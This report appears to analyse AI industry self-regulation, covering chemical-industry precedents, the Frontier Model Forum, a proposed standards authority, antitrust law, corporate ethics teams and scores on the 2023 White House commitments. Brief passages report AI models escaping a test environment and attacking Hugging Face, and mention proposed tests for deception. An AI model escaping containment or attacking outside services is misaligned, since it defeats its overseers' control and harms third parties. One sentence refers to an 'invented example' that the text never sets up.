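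Some scholars think an industry can regulate itself without formal penalties, because chief executives may be ashamed to report poor results in front of their peers, managers may come to share new values, and weaker companies may learn from stronger ones. The chemical industry tried this approach for more than a decade, and researchers have good data on the results.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

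In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and took the unusual step of requiring all its members to adopt it. Nash found that American trade associations had regulated their members in this way only in industries that the public saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

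The association's members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The rules covered procedures and left each company to set its own targets, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year, and during the 1990s the association expelled nobody for falling short. One of its board members described this as a gentle approach with no force behind it.

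King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked without sanctions. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox compared these members with the other companies.

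King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Because big plants release more than small ones, they then worked out how much a plant of a given size would normally release in its branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their branch of the industry, and to work in dirtier branches. They also tended to be larger and better known, so the industry's bad reputation could hurt them more. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by a small margin of about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a test that relied on the few companies that joined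 or left during the period. This suggests that membership didn't speed up improvement and may have slowed it.

The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so falling pollution among members does not by itself show that the programme worked. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to non-members. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others and so looked dirtier than they were.

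The program's effect on accidents may differ from its effect on emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that joining Responsible Care made accidents less likely, after accounting for companies choosing whether to join. If members mainly wanted to protect their shared reputation, they had more reason to prevent explosions than to cut emissions, because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while few people notice a slow decline in emissions.

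Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to its rivals after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care existed. This is a little worrying for AI, because it means an industry body can calm investors without making all the improvements it promises.

### Whether audits and penalties helped

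From 2005 the association required its members to have outsiders certify that they followed the programme. This should have helped if the main problem was that companies assessed their own compliance. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear effect on average emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

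These results count against the idea that an industry body becomes effective as soon as it adds outside auditors, but they don't prove that audits are useless. If members had already cut their accidents, the certifiers had less left to improve. Checking that a company has a plan for reducing waste may also do little to reduce pollution in the river beside its factory.

The nuclear industry had a stronger form of self-regulation. After Three Mile Island, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and the institute could turn to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its findings to the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox accept this but note that the nuclear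 industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and that regulation limited competition between nuclear companies.

King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes have pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks on members, and a way to revise their rules. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies. Unlike nuclear operators, these companies compete hard, and no federal regulator can yet order one of them to shut down a model.

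### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' first joint body, has much less power than even the chemical association had. It is a non-profit funded by its members, and it admits only companies that build frontier models and can show a commitment to safety. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces advice and research, including papers on how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and what a company's safety framework should contain. In October 2023 its founders and several philanthropic donors announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and about weaknesses and worrying new abilities in their models.

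The agreement to share information is probably the most useful of these. If one company finds a way around its model's safeguards, the same method may well work on its rivals' models, and the company loses little by warning them. Sharing also partly avoids the free-rider problem, because a member that never passes on a warning may stop receiving them.

But the Forum can't inspect a model, fine a member or delay a release. If a member ignored its advice on testing, the others could complain, or perhaps ask it to leave.

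### From Hassabis's proposal to a private authority

Hassabis wanted a body with more authority than the Forum. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, proposed that developers pay most of the cost of a standards body that the federal government would oversee. It would work in this way:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model. Smaller models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
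2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily hand them over for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The standards body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

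Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal. Amodei preferred a stricter plan, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared to the Federal Aviation Administration because it called for a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release. The two plans differ most in the early period, when Hassabis would rely on developers to participate voluntarily.

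The Trump administration considered a version of Hassabis's idea that summer. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described it as an independent regulator with industry input, and according to Fortune (2026) the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have supervised it. Fortune explains that the SEC is the only federal agency that Congress has explicitly empowered to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them, though overseeing tests for bioweapons knowledge would be unusual work for a financial regulator.

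After the draft executive order stalled, the companies kept planning a standards body without it. They were already discussing one before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Stan reported that by late September a working group had discussed several well-known people as possible chief executives of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the companies hoped to launch by early 2027.

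Each of the authority's three reported functions would fill a gap. Shared testing standards would let outsiders compare companies' results, which is hard when every developer designs its own tests. Shared incident rules would settle what developers have to report, such as whether a model's failed attempt to escape a test environment counts. Certifying auditors would settle who is competent to audit a frontier model. The companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to hire auditors by 31 December, probably before the authority has certified any.

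Testing may be the hardest part of a standards body's work. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper by three former officials and policy specialists, points out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being informative once every model does well on them, and a certificate may no longer apply after a developer updates its model.

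### How the planned authority compares with FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Like FINRA, the planned authority would get its money from industry, but current plans would give it few of these powers.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Planned authority, September 2026 |
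|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires most brokerage firms to join | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Nobody has to join |
| Government oversight | The SEC supervises it and approves most of its rules | Federal oversight | None |
| Fines | It can fine firms and individual brokers | Not mentioned | Not announced |
| Expulsion | An expelled firm loses most of its business with the public | A model that failed could not enter the US market | Not announced; an expelled developer could keep selling |
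| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |

The row on expulsion probably matters most. If FINRA expels a broker, the law bars that broker from most of its business. A developer that left the planned authority would lose a label. That loss might be serious if hospitals and banks refused to buy uncertified models, or if insurers charged more to cover them, but the authority would depend on those buyers and insurers to make expulsion a deterrent.

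Fines have a similar weakness. Even if the companies agreed by contract to pay them, a developer facing a large fine could resign instead. In the invented example, a fine of just over 20 was enough to deter cheating, but a developer would pay it only if staying in the authority was worth more than the fine.

Congress could fix much of this by making membership compulsory or by giving a federal agency the power to act on the authority's findings, as in the nuclear industry. The authority might make such a law easier to write, since legislators could adopt existing tests, but it might also lead them to decide that the industry is already dealing with the problem and no law is needed.

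### Who pays and who decides

Critics doubt that a standards body can judge AI companies impartially if those companies fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. It proposes that industry pay only for shared testing equipment, with no AI company's money going towards deciding what "safe" means. It also notes that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

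In a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but thinks they can't replace public oversight. Steele's position is close to what Hassabis first proposed.

The companies can point out that they employ most of the people who know how to test these models, and that they control access to the models, usually granting it one release at a time under a confidentiality agreement. A public body starting from nothing would be slow to build the same expertise. That is a good argument for involving the developers, but a weak one for leaving them in sole charge. FINRA, for example, draws on the securities industry's money and knowledge, but the SEC supervises FINRA.

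### The accusation of a cartel

Gomez of Cohere accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel", but he said in the same post that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is about "who writes them, who gets to participate", The Straits Times reported.

An American case shows that his fear is reasonable. In the mid-1960s a company called Hydrolevel began selling a new safety device for boilers. An employee of its main competitor helped run the engineering society committee that interpreted the boiler safety code. In 1971 he and his colleagues arranged for the society to issue a letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the competitor showed it to customers. That one letter from a respected body was enough to damage Hydrolevel without anyone having to rig the whole code. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

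Hassabis's proposal would have given smaller companies some protection by exempting models below the frontier and reserving board seats for independent experts and open-source developers. But the exemption would help Cohere only while its models stayed below the threshold. If Cohere caught up, it would face tests that its three largest competitors had helped to design, just when it most needed a neutral judge. Gomez has a commercial interest in making this argument, but it could still be right.

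*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, advised President Trump against the idea. Meta already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so it doesn't object to every joint body. It may dislike having three rivals write the tests for its models, or it may not want outside tests at all, which would fit its refusal to sign the EU's code of practice. Either way, a voluntary authority couldn't do much about Meta's opposition. Meta would still gain from any improvement in the industry's reputation, and an accident with one of its models could undo that improvement for everyone.

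### Antitrust law

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. The suit is about the slowdown, not the planned authority, and the subscribers will have to show that the executives had an agreement, not just the same opinion. But the authority would bring the same competitors together regularly, and future plaintiffs could cite those meetings as evidence.

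American courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared safety standard against the harm to competition. They are much harsher on rivals who agree to produce less or to stop competing on price, and good intentions don't help much. One professional society forbade engineers to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense, refusing to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, even where safety was at stake.

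This suggests that AI developers can probably agree on how to test a model for bioweapons knowledge, as long as the tests don't single out a competitor. An agreement to wait 75 days between models would be riskier, because customers would get new products later. The coordinated slowdown Hassabis suggests is therefore the part of his plan that most needs the government's involvement.

Penalties also raise an antitrust problem. King and Lenox list antitrust law among the reasons the chemical association couldn't easily punish its members. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why or giving him a hearing. A private AI authority that expelled a developer would need at least a fair procedure. FINRA is safer because courts have sometimes shielded self-regulation from antitrust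 claims where the SEC supervises it closely.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which discussions they consider lawful, and withdraw it if companies abused it. Guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers, so a cautious standards body might still rely on persuasion rather than penalties, as the chemical association did in the 1990s.

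## What ethics principles change inside companies

Whatever standards AI developers agree on, each company's staff will have to run the tests and decide what to do about bad results. Companies have had to do the same with their own principles since about 2018. Most of what researchers know about how they handle it comes from interviews with the people who do the work.

### From a principle to a launch decision

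Suppose a company promises "no unfair bias" and sells software that shortlists job applicants. Somebody has to turn the promise into a rule engineers can follow, such as shortlisting women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a rough sign of discrimination in hiring. Reviewers then question the design, and engineers test the product. If it shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 70%, so it fails. The engineers record this, and somebody decides whether to spend six weeks fixing the software or launch it on time.

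| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Managers turn the principle into a rule with a threshold | Nobody sets a threshold, so no result counts as a failure |
| Review | Reviewers question the design before engineers build it | The product team asks for a review a week before launch |
| Testing | Engineers compare the results for different groups | They lack the time, data or training |
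| Documentation | Engineers record the results and the product's limits | They fill in a form that no decision-maker reads |
| Authority | Somebody can delay the launch until the fault is gone | Reviewers can only advise, and the product manager has a deadline |

The company needs all five steps to work. If each works four times out of five, and the failures are independent, the company fixes a fault only about a third of the time:

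0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Real failures probably occur together in the same companies, because a company with no time for testing is unlikely to have time for reviews. Some companies would therefore do much better than this and others much worse.

Companies may be weakest at carrying out what reviewers recommend. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* cites a survey of algorithm auditors, 80% of whom had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Reviewers can also make the wrong decision. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved those rules. Meta said the passages were a mistake and removed them.

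### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what its staff do. A school principal, for example, may announce a new teaching policy but rarely visit classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. The recruitment company would be decoupled if it had a rule about shortlisting women but its engineers never ran the test.

Researchers also use the term when staff follow a policy that does little to achieve its purpose. Engineers might test every product for differences between men and women, file every report, and still sell software that unfairly rejects disabled applicants because no rule mentions disability. An auditor who checked only that the tests took place would miss the problem. Ali and colleagues expected to find this second kind in AI ethics. Public pressure makes it embarrassing for a company to ignore its own policy, but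 the results of ethics work are hard to measure, so a company can follow its policy without anyone knowing whether it helps.

A company's practice can decouple from its principles without the bad faith that most accusations of ethics washing allege. Executives may believe in their principles and still set launch dates that leave no time to apply them.

According to research by Lauren Edelman that Deng and colleagues cite, American companies responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by setting up personnel procedures. Courts then treated those procedures as evidence that an employer had taken care, even where its practices had not changed. Deng and colleagues suspect that the same thing may be starting to happen with AI.

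### What 24 companies had done by early 2021

De Laat compiled the fullest early record of what companies did after publishing their principles by searching the web for any steps that 24 companies had taken. Nineteen had their own principles, and the other five had only joined the Partnership on AI.

| Arrangements for governing AI | Companies |
|---|---|
| None that anyone could find | 14 |
| More diverse teams, to help reduce bias | 2 |
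| An internal ethics committee | 5 |
| An internal committee and an outside advisory group | 3 |

Three companies, SAP, Salesforce and Google's subsidiary DeepMind, had both internal and external committees. Google itself, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Facebook had only internal ones. De Laat took this as a sign that they didn't much want to give outsiders influence.

Half of the 24 companies had produced no training materials or software for responsible AI. Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of the rest. IBM's fairness toolkit included about ten methods for reducing bias, which let an engineer give some training examples more weight, change how the model learned, or adjust its predictions afterwards. Google's What-If tool let an engineer change one detail of a case and see whether the model's prediction changed. Staff at the three companies also proposed standard documents describing a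 dataset, a model or a complete AI service, so that a buyer could see, for example, whether a model worked equally well for old and young people.

The companies gave most of this software away, which also helped them attract customers and get free improvements from other programmers. De Laat concluded that these three companies were not merely ethics washing, which seems fair, since the tools took real research and other companies could use them. But publishing a tool doesn't mean a company's own product teams use it. De Laat could not tell whether any company had changed or stopped a project for ethical reasons, because companies described their procedures but not the results.

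The study may also have missed some work. De Laat searched only in English, and seven companies, including Apple and Samsung, had published nothing on the subject but may have worked on it privately.

About ten of the 24 companies publicly supported government regulation as well as self-regulation, mostly for risky uses such as facial recognition. SAP preferred a global code of conduct, which it called a "market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation". De Laat thinks some companies may at first have hoped their programmes would delay or weaken a law, but that from mid-2018 the largest began to accept that regulation was coming.

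### What became routine after 2023

The main evidence on more recent practice is a review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026. It covers 161 studies that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Some studies used more than one method, and 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners say about their companies, but much weaker evidence of whether their work made any product safer or fairer.

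| Activity | Studies up to 2022 | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness testing | Staff tested on their own initiative or after a public scandal | Many described established procedures, some of which began before anyone built a model |
| Explaining a model's decisions | Staff improvised | Companies set goals and formal requirements |
| Documentation | Often missing, with little reward for doing it | Specialists recorded test results and failures that users reported |
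| Software tools | Many practitioners had never heard of them | Many used them and adapted them to their own products |

In one of the early studies, organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. In others, developers found bias by accident or started checking for it after talking to a colleague. Some recent studies found that good documentation counted towards employees' performance targets. This change matters because it gives engineers a reason to do the work even if they don't care about it.

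Many studies found this trend, but most interviewed different people, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Once companies create jobs in responsible AI, researchers can more easily find people who hold them, and those people will naturally describe formal procedures. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They also thought their field was taking AI ethics more seriously than before, though this shows a change in attitudes more than in products.

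The participants were mostly American or European, and only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for how many studies included Americans, about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but Americans are the largest group either way. Most of the studies looked at older kinds of AI, such as models that predict who will repay a loan. Companies may find it harder to test a chatbot for fairness, because it can produce endless answers and nobody knows in advance whom they will affect. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which makes one of the fairness toolkits they discuss.

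More frequent testing isn't always done well. More than 120 of the papers found that people given this work often lacked the expertise for it. Some tried to make a model fair to women by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex. This often fails because a model can infer a person's sex from other details, such as a career break or the name of a women's college. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them and used the results to argue that their model was fair. Since the measures can conflict, someone who runs ten of them has a good chance of finding one that the model passes.

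### Why launches usually come first

More than 120 papers report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described teams that were too small and deadlines set by the people building the product. Some said they had time only for superficial checks for bias. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even less time and money for responsible AI than large companies.

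The interviews by Ali and colleagues show how this happens. They approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on ethics at technology or consulting firms with roughly 6,000 or more employees. Four worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics. Many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. The sample may therefore leave out the worst cases or include too many people with a grievance. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

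The ethics staff could rarely order a change to a product, even when their colleagues were friendly, and product teams often consulted them only after training the model. Acting on their suggestions that late meant rushing the work or missing a deadline. Several had better experiences when teams consulted them during design. In some cases they thought a feature should not use AI at all, which is hard to propose just before launch.

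Numerical targets made ethics work harder. Companies judged their teams on revenue or user numbers, and ethics staff struggled to prove that a harm they had prevented would have happened. One intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that restricting a harmful feature would lose the company less money than leaving it alone. He never found strong enough evidence. Engineers asked what score their model had to reach on a fairness test, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

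Frequent reorganisations were a further obstacle because ethics staff had little formal power and relied on knowing whom to persuade. They could suddenly lose those contacts in a reorganisation. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Some staff adapted by avoiding the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offering to help teams make a better product. This may work well when a fault also annoys customers, such as speech software that can't understand some accents, but it is less useful when the harm falls on people who never buy the product.

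In these circumstances, whether a problem was fixed depended heavily on who was willing to raise it, and raising it could be risky. One interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to become a whistle-blower with no protection. Others feared for their careers, and four would not let the researchers record them. Interviewees thought the risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

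The charge of ethics washing only partly fits the companies in this study. They had hired people who sincerely tried to change products and sometimes succeeded, but had not given them the authority to do so reliably.

### What happened to the dedicated teams

Companies that want to show they take ethics seriously often set up an ethics team, and several of the best-known teams have since closed or moved.

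| Date | Company | Team | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Ethics and society | Microsoft laid off the remaining members |
| November 2023 | Meta | Responsible AI | Most members moved to generative AI products |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Superalignment | OpenAI spread the work across its research teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | AGI readiness | OpenAI disbanded it |
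| Early 2026 | OpenAI | Mission alignment | Its seven members moved to other teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Preparedness | OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team |
| September 2026 | Google | AI responsibility | Google planned to move it from DeepMind to global affairs |

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The company cut those seven during wider layoffs, while it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. It kept its Office of Responsible AI and said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its principles. In 2024 it said more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. Microsoft thus continued this work, but the team it cut had specialised in helping designers turn company-wide rules into changes to particular products, which many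 companies struggle to do.

In one of its last projects, a Microsoft ethics team warned that the company's image generator might harm artists by copying their styles, and suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees told the newsletter Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test markets without blocking these prompts. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other, smaller changes.

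Meta said that members of its Responsible AI team would continue to support responsible development, and that the move would help the company meet its future needs. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks in new features. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and have people review new or complicated ones. That could give reviewers more time for hard cases, as long as the software correctly identifies them.

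OpenAI has reorganised its safety work most often. Its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more intelligent than people, lasted less than a year. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI dissolved it after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. In September 2024, OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. That team lasted about a year and a half. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

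OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The dispute is partly about what counts as a team, since nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities. In the original article, Constantin objected that no single team had an overall view of the risks any more. The head of safety may have one, but outsiders don't know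 whether she can stop a launch.

OpenAI's head of ethics left in August 2026 after less than a year, one of several prominent departures in a few weeks, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Calcalist lists the head of systems safety among the others, but also executives who had nothing to do with safety, so the departures may partly reflect general upheaval at the company.

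Google planned to move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Their worry was reasonable, because lobbyists who tell legislators that a model is safe would prefer that their colleagues not write that it is unsafe. The move would also take the team further from the engineers who build the models.

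Closing a central team can improve the work. Specialists who sit with engineers can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, as Ali's interviewees wanted. But they may then report to a manager whose main goal is to launch the product. A company could avoid this by having someone outside the product teams decide the specialists' pay and promotion. Public statements about reorganisations rarely include such details, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has spread the work around or reduced it.

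### When the work lasts

The support of senior executives matters most in the short run, because they can give reviewers the authority that a principle lacks. One of Ali's interviewees had heard that it would change everything if the chief executive made fairness one of the company's main targets. Executives can stop work when they want to. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Such a pause sets a company back in a race, but this one came after an attack that everyone knew about. An ethics reviewer who wants to delay a product before anything has gone wrong has a much harder case to make. Executive support can also disappear when one person leaves, as the Superalignment team found.

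Customer demand may last longer, because it doesn't depend on who runs the company. In two of the recent studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining models won support inside companies once customers visibly wanted it. If a bank's contract requires an explanation for every rejected loan, the supplier still needs someone to produce them after a reorganisation. Customer demand does little about faults that customers never see.

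An existing or expected law can protect people who aren't customers. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four of the review's surveys that asked them to rank their concerns, and privacy also has the most established law. Practitioners in Europe, where the rules are stricter, were consistently more aware of responsible AI. These comparisons don't prove that law made the difference, because privacy is also easier to define than fairness, and Europeans may already have cared more about responsible AI. But interviewees often named the EU's privacy law as the reason they knew about the subject.

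A law can also produce more decoupling. In studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators require less paperwork and instead make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Under such a rule, the recruitment company could still launch software that shortlisted women at 70% of the rate for men, if no other law prevented it, but a named manager would have to explain the decision in writing.

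## Whether public promises are kept

A company can shrink an ethics team without telling anyone, but a promise to a government is public, so outsiders can later check whether the company kept it. Researchers have scored AI companies on several promises made since 2023. They have relied mostly on what the companies publish about themselves, because they can't see what happens inside.

### The White House commitments of 2023

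In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous faults, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. The other promises were to share information, reward outsiders who report faults, mark AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer.

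Some of the promises are specific. For example, a company breaks its promise if it gives staff access to unreleased model weights when their jobs don't require it. But companies also committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean almost anything.

The first seven signatories also limited their promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than anything then on the market. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than the best one available without having promised to test it. For the companies that joined in September, the promises applied to models more powerful overall than the company's own best, which covered more models from companies that were behind.

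The companies said they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called the promises a first step towards binding obligations, so the clause was meant to keep them in place until a law passed. Congress still hasn't passed one. California and the European Union now regulate some of the same matters, including safety reports, so a company could argue that those parts of its promise have lapsed. It's unclear from the text whose regulations count or who decides.

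### How researchers scored the commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. (This is not the Wang who interviewed staff about their companies' fear of bad press.) The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, then gathered what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the cases where they disagreed.

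For example, the companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal model weights. To pass this indicator, a company needed public evidence that it ran such a programme for its own models or AI services.

| Company | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its safety policy referred to an insider risk programme | 1 |
| Salesforce | It sold insider threat detection to customers, but nothing showed that it protected its own AI this way | 0 |
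| Amazon | Nothing specific to its main AI model | 0 |
| OpenAI | None found | 0 |
| Palantir | None needed, because the researchers didn't consider it a frontier developer | 1 |

Anthropic was the only company of the 16 to pass on evidence, and the evidence was a passage in its own policy.

OpenAI had the highest total, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 52% in the abstract of their conference paper, but the detailed scores add up to 256 points out of 480, or 53%.

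| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 4 | 92% |
| Publishing reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

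Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on securing model weights. The average score of 17% counts Palantir as a zero, but in the detailed scores Palantir gets full marks by default, which raises the average to 23%.

The 92% for marking AI-generated content is inflated for the same reason. Half the companies had no main model that produced images or sound, so they got all four points automatically. Without the points for promises that didn't apply, the overall average falls to about 50%, and Palantir loses half of its 14 points.

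Companies scored best on disclosures that help sales. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five reported tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every kind of risk listed in the commitments. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself could earn a company two points out of 30, so it accounts for at most 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups. The rest may be because the members are large developers with staff to write safety documents.

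### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues used only documents that the companies had published, not leaks or news reports, so a company controls its own score on a test like this. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A zero on any of the others may mean that the company broke its promise or that it kept it without publishing evidence.

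Companies have a good reason to withhold some details about security, since a full description of their defences would help a thief. But at least one company said something relevant on each of the three security indicators, so the companies that said nothing could probably have said more.

A pass can also mislead, because companies got credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Meta's lax internal rules on chatbots and children did not become public until eight months after the cut-off.

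Leaving news reports out of the scoring matters most for testing. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, cites a whistleblower who told The Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. Staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI still earned the point for internal red-teaming because its documents described the tests.

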